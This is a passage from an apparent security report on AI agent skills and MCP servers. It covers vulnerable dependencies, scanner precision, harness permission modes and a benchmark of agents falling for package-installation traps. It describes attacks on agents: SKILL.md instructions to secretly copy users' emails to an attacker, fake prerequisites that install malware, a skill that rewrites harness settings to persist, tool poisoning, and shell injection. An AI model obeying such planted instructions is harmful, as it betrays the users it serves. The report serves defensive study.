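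Maintainers had released fixes for 83.1% of these vulnerabilities before the flaws appeared in a public database. The fixes often don't reach users because packages further up the dependency tree still require the old versions. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that their count may overstate the danger, since a program can include vulnerable code and never run it.

### Old vulnerabilities in new skills

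The most thorough study of inherited vulnerabilities in agent tools is by Li and colleagues. In their March 2026 scan of ClawHub's 48,682 skills, they also compared the skills' dependencies with the OSV database. They could check only skills with a Python requirements file or an npm lockfile, and could determine exact dependency versions for 3,128 of them. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used at least one version with a known CVE, or 3.2% of the registry.

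Li and colleagues call 78.3% of the 1,555 skills "born vulnerable" because at least one of the CVEs was already public when the author published the skill. Among the skill-CVE pairs where the CVE came first, it had typically been public for 676 days, and in 98.6% of these pairs the author could have used a fixed version instead.

The 78.3% is probably too high, because authors often name a Python package without a version, and the scanner then selects one that may not be the version users had. Among the 762 skills where the author had pinned a vulnerable version, 57.1% were born vulnerable.

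Li and colleagues describe this as the reverse of npm, where the 2022 study found that 93% of CVEs entered dependency trees before they were disclosed. But that percentage counts each arrival of a CVE in a tree, while the 78.3% counts every skill with at least one CVE that was already public when the skill was published. The difference is still large when CVEs are counted individually, with 58.5% of cases on ClawHub already public at publication, compared with about 7% of arrivals on npm.

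Most of the difference between the skills and the npm packages disappears when counted by package. The 2022 study followed 53,541 npm packages across versions over time. About 20,600 of them had a known vulnerability in their dependency tree at some point, and half of those already had one on the day of release. The skills were also much younger than the npm packages. Most had existed for a few months at most, which left little time for researchers to disclose new flaws in their dependencies. As the skills age, the share of affected skills that were already vulnerable at release should fall, even if skill authors don't become more careful.

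Very few people also account for much of the problem on ClawHub. The command `pip freeze` lists every Python package on a computer with its exact version, whether or not a particular project needs it. Five authors included such lists in their skills, and these lists contain 1,158 of the 1,350 exact pins to vulnerable Python package versions. One author copied a single 127-line list into 40 skills, which accounts for 1,092 of those pins.

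### Why the old versions stay

Six months later, Li and colleagues scanned the affected skills that were still listed. They could determine the status of 16,153 pairs of skill and CVE. The vulnerability was still present in 88.7% of them, and skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7%. Most of the skills had not been abandoned, since 55% had a new release in the meantime.

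On npm, packages that accept a range of versions get many fixes without any work by their authors. In the 2022 study, 60% of the CVEs that entered a dependency tree later disappeared from it this way, after 371 days on average. Exact versions hindered these fixes. At least one appeared on 53% of the paths that remained vulnerable, compared with 26% of those that were fixed. A `pip freeze` list contains only exact versions, so a skill that uses one can't get fixes this way.

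Li and colleagues argue that update bots such as Dependabot help less with skills that were already vulnerable when released. A bot can pass on a fix that comes out after the skill, but these skills' authors didn't use a fix that had long been available, so no later event would prompt the bot to act. This applies only to bots that wait for new events, because a bot that checks every dependency when the author first turns it on would find even a two-year-old CVE.

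The bigger obstacles are probably that skill authors rarely use such bots and that a fix takes several steps to reach users. Even if an author accepts the bot's proposal on GitHub, the author must still publish a new version on ClawHub, and each user must replace the old copy. Copies published under other authors' names must be fixed separately. Checking dependencies at publication, as Li and colleagues recommend, would avoid most of these problems.

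### Can an attacker reach the flaw?

A vulnerability is reachable if input can get to the faulty code when somebody uses the software. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can only plant text where the agent will read it, as in their travel skill example. The attack works if the agent passes part of that text to the skill and that part reaches the vulnerable function.

Most of the vulnerable packages fail long before this point. The researchers sorted all 21,012 skill-CVE pairs by how the skill uses the package.

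| Use of the vulnerable package | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Declared, but the skill never loads it | 9,239 |
| Only for development | 5,220 |
| Only in test files | 1,414 |
| Loaded when the skill runs | 5,139 |

They then read the code and found that in 47 of the 1,555 affected skills (3.0%), the agent's input could reach the function that a CVE describes. Most of these 47 are not very worrying. Fifteen leak a password only if the user keeps it in a particular file, and just five have a type of flaw that seems useful for attacking an agent, such as one that lets an attacker run code.

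The team also tried to exploit 40 cases in a sandbox. None of the 14 attempts on vulnerable dependencies succeeded, whereas 21 of the 22 attempts on flaws in the skills' own code did. The cases aren't a random sample, because the team picked some of them to cover different types of flaw. Even in a random sample, zero successes in 14 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 19%. But the difference makes sense, because a skill's own script exists to receive input from the agent, while a vulnerable library function is one of hundreds that the script may never call.

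The 3.0% figure probably doesn't apply to MCP servers. Many of the CVEs in the study let an attacker overload a server, which doesn't matter for a script that runs for two seconds and stops. In one sandbox case, the skill used vulnerable code from the web library aiohttp, but an attacker would have had to connect to it from another computer. A remote MCP server accepts such connections, so more of its inherited vulnerabilities may be reachable.

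A rating tool would also have to judge reachability without weeks of manual code review. The usual method is to build a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, and to dismiss a flaw if no path leads to it. *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) tested such verdicts by running two Python programs. The first program executed 113 of the 123 functions that the call graph had marked as unreachable, and the second executed 19 of 24. The call graph often missed functions that the program stored in a variable and called later, and a single missing link can make dozens of functions look unreachable.

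Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski chose these two programs because their automatic and handmade call graphs disagreed, so the error rates are surely higher than usual. Li and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by reading the code themselves, and a second reviewer agreed with the first on 49 of 50 skills. An automatic rating should treat "no path found" as "unknown". Dismissing a flaw is safer when the skill never loads the package, and this check removes about three quarters of the alerts.

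### The test with a live agent

Li and colleagues also tested whether a real agent would execute a command hidden in outside content. They ran the test with 200 skills that their scanner had flagged for flaws in the skills' own code, and the agent executed the command with 97 of them (48.5%).

In 95 of those 97 cases, the attack took effect before any of the skill's code ran. The agent had copied the attacker's text into the command that starts the skill, and the shell, which interprets such commands, executed the hidden part. When the team repeated the test with a tool that starts programs without a shell, the attack succeeded with only 10 skills, or 5.0% of the original 200. Manual review had confirmed a flaw in all ten. Most of the attacks therefore depended on how the harness runs commands, and no rating of the skill would have predicted them.

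The agent used gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that was already weak and outdated when the researchers ran the test. In a pilot with five skills, the larger gpt-4o refused obvious code but could still pass on harmful text that looked like an ordinary web address or date. Current models would probably refuse more often, so 48.5% is not a good estimate for the agents people use now. The difference between starting a program through a shell and starting it directly should change less with newer models, because text that never goes through a shell can't trigger this attack, whatever the model does.

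### When the CVE count is zero

The ClawHub figures cover only the roughly 6% of skills with a dependency file that the scanner could use. For the rest, a rating of "0 known vulnerabilities" would mean only that the tool had nothing to scan. Some of these skills are plain text with no dependencies, but others contain prose that instructs the agent to install a package.

CVEs for agent tools themselves are rare too. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and confirmed only 24 vulnerabilities in MCP software as of February 2026. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) used different criteria and found 35 in open-source MCP servers as of the same month. Adding security advisories and bug reports from 100 GitHub projects raised that total to 53, in 45 servers. The numbers have presumably grown since,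 but the official registry lists tens of thousands of servers, so a server without a CVE has most likely never been examined.

Scanners also have trouble identifying which MCP servers a project uses. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 85.2% list their servers in a file, but the file has no standard name. A scanner that looks for `package.json` will find an application's npm packages but may miss every MCP server the application depends on.

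### How much weight each should get

A skill's rating should give almost no weight to the raw number of CVEs. In the ClawHub study, 3.0% of skills with a dependency alert had a vulnerability that the agent's input could reach. When the scanner flagged a skill's own code, manual review confirmed the flaw 37% of the time. An alert about a skill's own code was therefore about twelve times as likely to be right as a dependency alert, and the confirmed flaws were mostly of a more dangerous type.

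A rating can still use individual CVEs. If a package that the skill loads has a CVE that would let an attacker run code or read files, that CVE should count heavily until somebody shows that input can't reach the vulnerable code. CVEs in packages that the skill never loads should not count as vulnerabilities. They are at most a mild sign of carelessness, and often only show that the author used `pip freeze`. All CVEs should get more weight for MCP servers that accept connections from other computers, at least until somebody repeats the ClawHub study for them.

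The best measure of a dependency tree's risk of a malicious update is the number of different people who can publish something in it. If p is small, the risk grows almost in proportion to that number, so a tool that depends on 40 maintainers deserves a clearly worse rating than one that depends on four, but the difference between 40 and 45 hardly matters. The number should count for less when versions are pinned. Once a rating includes it, depth adds little except a rough guide to how slowly fixes will arrive. High amplification shouldn't lower a score by itself, but it is a good reason to review more than the top-level skill, as with the three harmless-looking references in `windows-95-web-designer`.

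## Signals that packages do not have

A skill can have flawless dependencies and a publisher with years of honest work, and still contain an instruction that makes the agent act against its user. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill with instructions to send hidden copies of messages to an attacker's address without asking or telling the user. A developer who noticed such a line in a package's documentation would uninstall the package, but an agent may follow it. Package ratings have no signal for this, because a package manager never acts on documentation.

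### Text that the model treats as instructions

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill when a session starts, and loads the rest of SKILL.md when the user's request matches the description. The model also reads the descriptions of MCP tools, and security researchers call instructions hidden in them "tool poisoning".

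Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillsMetric* that harnesses typically insert the text of SKILL.md as if it were a message from the user, with an instruction to follow it carefully. The model then cannot reliably distinguish a stranger's instructions from the user's.

Many risky instructions come from honest authors who want to make installation easy. A common one is `curl | bash`, which downloads a script from the web and runs it immediately, with no version number or hash to check. Li and colleagues searched ClawHub for twelve such patterns and found matches in 3,440 SKILL.md files and 102 installer scripts. After checking matches by hand, they estimated that 910 SKILL.md files (1.9% of the registry) and 40 installers contained a genuinely risky command.

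Most of the false matches came from a single pattern, which looks for commands that export a secret. It produced 2,232 of the 3,440 matches, and most of those 2,232 were security warnings and placeholders. For `curl | bash`, 95% of matches under an installation heading were real instructions, compared with 48% elsewhere, so a scanner that takes the heading into account can avoid many false alarms. A real instruction does nothing until the model runs the command, so 910 is a count of files that could lead an agent to do something risky, not of harmful installations.

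SKILL.md matters even more in malicious skills. Liu and colleagues labelled 632 harmful elements in 157 malicious skills and found 532 (84.2%) in SKILL.md files and 8.5% in scripts. But 370 of the 632 came from one publisher's 85 near-identical skills. Without that publisher, the share in SKILL.md may be lower than 84.2%, though it is at least 62% (162 of 262), which is the share if all 370 were in SKILL.md.

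Only 209 of the 632 elements were attempts to manipulate the agent through instructions, even though 84.2% of the elements were in SKILL.md. At least 323 of those in SKILL.md must therefore have been something else, such as commands that download a script or collect credentials. A scanner can search for these much as it would in a script, provided it reads the file.

A scanner can detect some problems only by reading a skill's text and code together. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 17,022 skills and found 520 that exposed credentials, by accident or on purpose. In 76.3% of the cases, neither the text nor the code was enough on its own to reveal the problem.

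Of the 703 malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected from public sources, 607 used a fake prerequisite. For example, one skill for Google Workspace had a "Prerequisites" section with instructions for the agent to download a program called openclaw-agent from an outside address and run it.

Twelve of the 703 attacked the agent itself. A skill called project-init added a command to the harness's settings that downloaded and ran the attacker's code at the start of every later session, even if the user never used the skill again. Changes to the harness's settings are therefore worth a separate warning in a rating.

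### What a tool can reach

A tool's authority is the set of files, accounts and commands it can use, and it largely determines L, the size of the loss if something goes wrong. In their study of leaked credentials, Chen and colleagues explain that many harnesses give skills ambient authority, which means an installed skill inherits all the privileges of the program that runs it. These include access to configuration files, cloud credentials and the network, and nobody approves each credential separately. A skill that converts recipes may therefore be able to do as much damage as one that deploys servers.

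Recording what a skill needs is still useful. A harness could then grant only those permissions, and a recipe converter that reads cloud credentials would stand out. Liu and colleagues compared what 157 malicious skills did with what their descriptions said. In 115 of them (73.2%), two researchers could not infer at least one capability from the public description, most often a connection to an undisclosed address. Liu and colleagues consider this comparison the most productive way to find malicious skills.

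That conclusion goes further than the data, because there is no figure for honest skills to compare with the 73.2%. Honest developers also forget to mention things, such as a request that checks for updates. *SkillsMetric* gives a mismatch between declared and actual capabilities the lowest weight of its five scoring components, 0.10, because declarations in ordinary skills are too inconsistent to justify a higher one. The component that traces data from a sensitive source to an outside address has a weight of 0.30.

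A language model can partly make up for missing declarations by inferring what a skill should need. In *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a small model reads SKILL.md and lists the capabilities the skill's purpose requires. Network access, for example, would be normal for a deployment skill but odd for one that processes documents. The model then compares this list with the behaviour that other tools found in the files, and considers innocent explanations for anything unexpected. The system reached an F1 score of 0.905 on the benchmark by Guo and colleagues and 0.807 on a harder one based on the malicious skills from Liu and colleagues' study.

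The weakness of this approach is that it takes the list of expected capabilities from the publisher's own text. A publisher can describe a "backup" feature that uploads the user's files, and the upload will look normal. In Liu and colleagues' data, 42 malicious skills had no undocumented capabilities, so a description that matches what a skill does is only weak evidence that the skill is safe.

Authority also depends on where a tool runs. A local MCP server can usually read the user's disk. A remote one receives only what the agent sends it, but its answers could lead the agent to send more. Kraishan's scan found that 2.09% of remote servers and 1.25% of local ones had code that seemed to claim overly broad access or to pass a user's credential on to another service. Three quarters of the broad-access findings were false positives, so the difference is tentative. But a credential is clearly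 harder to protect once it is on a machine the user doesn't control.

Registries record little about what access a tool needs. An entry in the official MCP registry shows whether a server runs locally or remotely, but not which files or accounts it uses. For skills, the main source is the header of SKILL.md, where some authors list the credentials the skill needs. SkillsMP and skills.rest mostly index public GitHub repositories, so they probably can't add much that the author left out. Even a complete registry entry would show only the access a tool requests, not the access the harness grants it.

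### How often a scanner is right

Many of these signals come from automated scanners, so a rating depends on how accurate the scanners are. Precision is the share of a scanner's findings that are correct, and recall is the share of real problems that it finds. In the MCP census, Kraishan used the precision for each class of weakness to correct the prevalence figures:

corrected prevalence = share of servers flagged × precision.

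| Weakness | Precision | Servers flagged | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpinned dependency | 0.93 | 2.96% | 2.75% |
| User's credential passed on | 0.79 | 0.68% | 0.54% |
| Open to the network without authentication | 0.71 | 9.57% | 6.83% |
| Requests to unchecked addresses | 0.71 | 1.33% | 0.95% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.38 | 0.69% | 0.26% |
| Overly broad access | 0.24 | 0.88% | 0.21% |
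| Command injection | 0.17 | 1.06% | 0.18% |

The scanner does well when it only has to check a single line of text, such as whether a dependency has an exact version number. Command injection is harder to detect because the scanner would have to follow data through the program. It flagged 152 servers for this flaw, of which perhaps 25 had it. One person checked a sample by hand. Because the sample was small, the true precision for command injection could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.31.

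Scanners missed little in this test, where only two of 120 files without findings had a real problem. A rating tool could use findings from the reliable classes directly and treat a command-injection finding as a reason to examine the code. A language model can do part of that work. When Li and colleagues had one review their 848 alerts about flaws in skills' own code, precision rose from 37% to 60%, but the model dismissed about a tenth of the real flaws. When it saw whole functions instead of a few lines, precision reached 66.5%, but it dismissed more than a third of the real flaws.

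Malice is harder to detect than carelessness because honest and hostile skills often do the same things. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) presents a library of skills for researchers and reports that a scanner found critical problems in 11 of the skills. Eight of the 11 name a credential in their header. The library's maintainers say that scanners routinely raise false alarms about skills that read their own API key and contact their own service. They have an interest in saying so, but the explanation is plausible because a weather skill, for example, has to do both to fetch a forecast.

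### Searching registries for malicious skills

*MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MalSkills, a detector that tries to take this context into account. It first finds sensitive operations, such as reading a password or contacting a server, in a skill's instructions, scripts and configuration files. It then traces how data moves between these operations. Reading a cloud credential and uploading a diagnostic report may both be innocent, but not if the credential is in the report. Finally, it uses fixed rules and a language model to assess the result.

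On a test set of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, MalSkills caught 92 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five benign ones. Without the language model's final judgement, it wrongly flagged 49 benign skills, so that step removes most of the false positives. The researchers then ran MalSkills on 150,108 skills from seven registries. It flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 of these as malicious.

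| Registry | Skills collected | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 252 | 230 |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 97 | 25 |
| skills.sh | 30,789 | 11 | 7 |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 51 | 25 |
| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 58 | 35 |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 39 | 20 |
| skills.rest | 9,643 | 112 | 58 |

(The first column includes about 14,700 duplicates, which the team removed before the scan.)

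Of the 400 malicious skills, 262 came from ClawHub, Skills Directory and skills.sh, which all had their own security checks. A listing on a registry with checks is therefore weak evidence of safety, though the checks may still have been useful, since nobody knows how many malicious skills they had already kept out. The registries had not yet confirmed the 400 cases when the study appeared.

MalSkills was right about 91% of the skills it flagged on ClawHub, but only 46% of those it flagged elsewhere. One reason may be that the known malicious skills in its test set all came from ClawHub, so the team developed the detector with that kind of attack in mind. Precision measured on one registry may therefore not hold on another, even if malicious skills are equally common on both.

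Liu and colleagues ran suspicious skills to see what they did. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from SkillsMP and skills.rest. They searched these for 14 patterns, using a language model to help interpret the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated environment with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the others were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers. The registries later removed all 157 malicious skills.

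Seeing a skill send a fake key to an undisclosed server is much stronger evidence of an attack than a pattern match, but running skills also misses a lot. The researchers reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged 1.9% of that sample to be missed attacks, which would mean about 80 more malicious skills among all the candidates. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not activated within 60 seconds, and the researchers don't report how many of these skills would have done harm. They did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

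Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that 157 is too low. They ran the published version of Liu and colleagues' scanning system on the 57 of those 157 skills that they could still retrieve, and it detected only six. It found nine of the 100 malicious skills in Wang and colleagues' own test set. They point out that Liu and colleagues designed the system for a large survey, not as a general detector.

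Still, the estimates for SkillsMP are fairly close. Liu and colleagues confirmed 136 malicious skills among 73,193, or 0.19%. Chen and colleagues found 83 in a random sample of 17,022 from February, or 0.49%, and MalSkills led to the discovery of 35 among 11,064, or 0.32%. Because different methods gave similar results, the true share of detectable malicious skills on SkillsMP in early 2026 was probably a few in a thousand. That excludes malicious skills that all three methods tend to miss.

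### One scanner, four tests

Benchmarks measure the accuracy of detectors more directly. One of the largest, by Guo and colleagues, contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 benign ones. The researchers generated 3,214 of the malicious skills with a language model to cover attacks that are rare in practice, and kept only those whose harmful behaviour they could confirm by running them with a coding agent. They then tested twelve configurations of existing skill scanners.

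Sentry's scanner with a language model performed best overall. It found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the 4,000 benign ones. VirusTotal flagged only four benign skills but found 21.6% of the malicious ones. It did better on the 703 skills that real attackers had published, finding 87.9%. Two accounts supplied 81% of those skills, and most delivered ordinary malware. VirusTotal found 99.3% of the published skills that delivered malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials. A clean VirusTotal result is therefore good evidence that a skill doesn't deliver known malware, but almost no evidence that it won't ask the agent to hand over a password.

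Scanners built for ordinary packages did poorly on skills. Datadog's GuardDog found 15.4% of the malicious skills. Microsoft's OSSGadget found 97.3%, but it also flagged 3,587 of the 4,000 benign skills.

The benign labels are a weak point because Guo and colleagues gave them to the most downloaded skills on ClawHub that had passed its checks, and both popularity and those checks have proved unreliable. A few of the skills counted as false alarms may actually be malicious. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) also identifies six skills labelled malicious, two of them from this benchmark, in which its researchers could find nothing harmful. That is too few to change the overall results.

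The choice of test skills can matter more than the choice of scanner. Two other benchmarks, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), also include Cisco's Skill Scanner, so its results can be compared across four tests.

| Test | Scanner setting | Malicious skills found | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | With language model | 96% | 23% |
| Guo and colleagues | With language model | 93% | 37% |
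| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With language model | 85% | 67% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Number of alerts | 91% | 55% |
| Guo and colleagues | Fixed rules only | 36% | 10% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

Settings explain part of the variation, but the share of benign skills flagged still ranges from 23% to 67% when the scanner uses a language model. A rating of only "passed Cisco's scanner" is therefore hard to interpret without the scanner's version, its settings and the kind of skills used to measure its accuracy.

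A score that adds up alerts can rank benign skills as riskier than malicious ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, the scanner OSS-Detect-Backdoor produced an average of 11.7 alerts for each benign skill and 6.3 for each malicious one. Agreement between different methods looks more promising. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), two detectors both flagged 133 skills, and only three of these were false alarms. Some of the other 130 were security testing tools, which are offensive by design but don't attack their users.

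Publishers can also hide harmful instructions from scanners or spread a harmful action over several files. If the scanner is a language model, the text it examines may be written to influence its verdict. However, when Guo and colleagues generated their test skills, thoroughly hidden instructions worked less reliably than ones that looked like a normal part of the skill.

### Why the MCP census found no tool poisoning

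Kraishan scanned 14,353 MCP servers for tool poisoning and found none, but skill registries have held hundreds of malicious entries. Ou and colleagues cite Cisco as saying that one campaign, ClawHavoc, planted more than 800 malicious skills on ClawHub, about a fifth of the registry. That share must date from when ClawHub had around 4,000 skills, since it had more than ten times as many in March 2026.

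The census of MCP servers and the studies of skills counted different things, so their results don't show that MCP servers are much safer than skills. The census didn't look for malware in a server's code, so a server that sent the user's SSH keys to a stranger could have passed without a finding. Tool poisoning was the only class in the census that involved malicious instructions, while the skill studies counted every kind of malicious behaviour, most of it data theft or malware delivery.

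A fairer comparison would use only skills that attack through instructions. In Wang and colleagues' study, 26 of the 400 malicious skills mainly tried to override the agent's instructions or deceive it. Those 26 were 0.017% of all the skills scanned. In Liu and colleagues' data, 24 of 98,380 skills (0.024%) tried to override instructions, although a looser definition of manipulation would include more. There were no cases of tool poisoning among 14,353 MCP servers, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.027%, so the results for skills and servers are compatible on this narrow measure.

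The limit of 0.027% is also too low. Kraishan could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 repositories, so for most servers the scanner had no tool descriptions to search. With 4,238 as the sample size, the upper limit is about 0.09%, or roughly 20 servers in the whole registry. Kraishan also didn't run or contact any servers, so the scanner would have missed a description that a server creates or changes while running. Kraishan acknowledges that it would also have missed a disguised description.

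The populations also differ. The official MCP registry's identity check makes bulk uploads under invented names a little harder. ClawHub attracted large campaigns soon after OpenClaw became popular, and a few publishers can dominate the count. Counting each campaign once would reduce the 85 near-identical skills in Liu and colleagues' study to one, and their total from 157 to at most 73. *Technical Report* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, counts copies under different names separately, while Wang and colleagues removed duplicates before counting.

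Definitions can change the result far more than this. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports potentially dangerous patterns in 26.1% of skills, over 150 times the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. It attributes most of these patterns to negligence and reports signs of possible malice in 5.2% of skills, but these signs were not confirmed by running the skills.

The census is good evidence that obvious tool poisoning is rare among open-source MCP servers, but it provides almost no evidence about how many servers are malicious in other ways. Measuring that would require running a large sample of them with fake credentials, as Liu and colleagues did with skills. Until somebody does, a clean scan should count as evidence only about the weaknesses the scanner could have found, and the server's rating for malice should usually remain "unknown".

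## What changes when an agent does the installing

Even an accurate rating helps only if someone checks it before installation. The people who developed package signals expected the user to be a developer who chooses a component, knows why the project needs it, and can pause before running the install command. That developer can weigh a low Scorecard result against a good reputation, compare two alternatives, or ask a colleague, but an agent may do none of these things. How much this matters depends on how carefully people chose components before agents did it for them.

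### How people choose dependencies

Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *Trusting code in the wild*, surveyed 285 developers who contribute to popular packages for the Rust programming language. Only 24% said they always or often review the code before adding or updating a dependency, while 51% said the reputation of the people behind the code always or often affects how carefully they review it. Among other factors, they named popularity most often. Many said a project has too many dependencies to read them all, and 44 answers described skimming the changes, for example in a changelog.

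These respondents are probably more careful than the average developer, since other people depend on their code. Even so, they often didn't know the people whose reputation was supposed to guide them. Hamer and colleagues showed each respondent ten names. In 1,375 cases, the respondent and the named person had changed the same file within 30 days of each other, or one had reviewed the other's code. In 41% of them, the respondent had never heard of that person.

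Better information might not change many developers' choice of package. *What's in a Package?* (2024) surveyed 110 developers about what they would do if they knew which security-sensitive functions each package calls. 44.6% said they would take this into account, but that includes the 20% of respondents who would keep the package they had already chosen and use the information next time. Only about a quarter would use it to decide which package to install now. Even that share may be too high, because only 1.4% of the developers contacted gave a valid response, and they are probably more interested in security than most.

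People also make mistakes that a quick check should prevent. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) mentions the outdated package sklearn, which carries a notice to install scikit-learn instead. It still had almost 1.8 million downloads in a month, though automated builds surely account for many of them. In a more harmful case, attackers got into about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious VS Code extension, according to the *Cyber Brief (May 2026)* from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions.

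So an agent rarely replaces an audit. It replaces a quick look at a name and a reputation, which sometimes catches a problem. It also removes a limit on speed, because a person can install only so many components in a day. The expected number of harmful installations is

n × q × (1 − c),

where n is the number of components that the person or agent considers installing, q is the share of them that are harmful, and c is the share of harmful ones that the person or agent catches. Suppose q is one in 1,000. A developer who considers five components a month and catches 20% of the harmful ones will have 0.004 harmful installations a month. An agent that considers 100 and catches 90% will have 0.01, or two and a half times as many, although it is by far the better reviewer. (All these figures are invented.)

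### Which agents install without asking

Whether a person still sees the install command depends on the harness and its settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, developers originally had to turn it on. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, unless somebody has changed the setting. Morph's *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions (2026)*, a vendor's guide, dates the change to late September 2026.

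According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the classifier lets the agent install dependencies declared in the project's lockfile or manifest, the file that lists what a project needs. It blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, and installations that bypass a company's internal registry. The rule for declared dependencies relies on the project's own files, which an attacker would try to change. If a package counts as declared once the agent adds it to the manifest, the rule also covers packages that the agent picked itself.

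OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter default for its agent, Codex. On a user's machine, Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment without network access, so it must ask before downloading a package. If the user gives the sandbox network access, Codex no longer asks before downloading, because it asks only about actions that go beyond the sandbox.

| Product | Package installation by default | Settings that remove the user's approval | Settings that require it |
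|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the terminal | The classifier reviews it | Auto mode (the default), or `bypassPermissions`, which skips the classifier too | `permissions.defaultMode: "default"`, or an "ask" rule for install commands |
| Codex on the user's machine | Codex asks the user for network access | `network_access = true`; `approvals_reviewer = "auto_review"`, which asks a second agent; or `--yolo`, which removes the sandbox and all questions | `approval_policy = "on-request"` and `approvals_reviewer = "user"`, with network access off |

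A company can remove auto mode from Claude Code for all its developers by setting `permissions.disableAutoMode` to `"disable"`. If a user starts Copilot's command-line agent with `--yolo`, or Cursor's with `--force`, the agent runs commands without asking.

The cloud version of Codex separates installation from the agent's work. A setup phase with network access installs the specified dependencies, and then the agent works offline by default. The user's secrets are available only during setup. This protects them from the agent, but a malicious install script could read them because it would run during setup.

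Agent tools can also change without a new install command. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Codex always asks the user before calling an MCP tool whose own description marks it as destructive. This may give the user a chance to stop a harmful call caused by an honest publisher's mistake, but a malicious publisher can leave out the mark.

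None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested in June 2026 automatically checked a package's source, its known vulnerabilities or even whether it existed. A package's age or number of maintainers could affect the decision to install it only if the model looked that information up.

### Twelve traps in setup instructions

Bagmar and Saraf measured how well agents do without such checks. They created twelve scenarios, each a Python project with working code and a trap in its documentation, setup files or an error message. They tested nine combinations of seven models and four harnesses. Claude Code ran Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Copilot ran Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, Codex ran three GPT models, and Cursor chose a model automatically. Every agent got the same request to set up the project, install its dependencies and check that it worked. The request didn't mention security.

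Five scenarios used ten packages with three runs each, and the others used a single example with ten runs. One scenario had two versions, which makes 230 runs per pair and 2,070 in total. A run counted as caught only if the agent avoided the trap or warned about it before installing anything. A later warning counted as a miss, because a malicious package could already have run its code. Fixed rules classified each run by the packages, versions and sources on the machine at the end, and by whether the agent had given a warning. If these two signals conflicted, a language model helped classify the run.

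Adding up the results of all nine pairs gives these totals:

| Class | Trap | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Obvious misspelling | 268 of 270 |
| Name | Misspelling in the manifest | 270 of 270 |
| Name | Different hyphen or dot | 217 of 270 |
| Name | Misspelling with a plausible explanation | 234 of 270 |
| Name | Project files that disagree about a name | 90 of 90 |
| Name | 377 misspellings in one list | 44 of 90 |
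| Source | Private registry that also replaces a public package | 55 of 90 |
| Source | Untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| Source | Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 |
| Source | Untrusted registry hidden in a dependency list | 25 of 90 |
| Version | Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| Settings | Installer settings that point to an untrusted registry | 30 of 90 |
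| Program output | Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 |

The agents caught 92% of the traps in the first four name scenarios, but 35% of those with untrusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect that the models have seen many misspelled names in security advisories, whereas companies routinely configure additional registries, which are rarely malicious. If so, agents and people have different weaknesses, since misspelled names have long been one of the most effective ways to trick people.

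Many warnings came too late. In 68 of the 91 misses in those four name scenarios, the agent noticed the wrong name only after running the install command. Adding more misspelled names also didn't make every agent more suspicious. When one list contained 377 of them, three pairs caught the problem in all ten runs and three caught it in none.

The agents were far more suspicious of error messages than of the project's own files. This is a concern for skills, because harnesses typically present SKILL.md to the model as if the user had written it. The experiment didn't include skills, but agents may well trust an instruction in SKILL.md at least as much as one in a README.

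These totals weight all nine pairs equally, so they don't show how well the average user's agent would do. Cursor caught 96 of its 230 traps, while Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught 200. The team also tested each source trap by repeating a single example, so an agent that caught it ten times out of ten might still miss other untrusted registries. Smaller tests on npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager, had similar results for sources. The rates describe agents from June 2026. Anthropic's documentation already lists newer models, including Sonnet 5, Haiku 5.5 and the Fable series, so current agents may do better.

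### The same model in another harness

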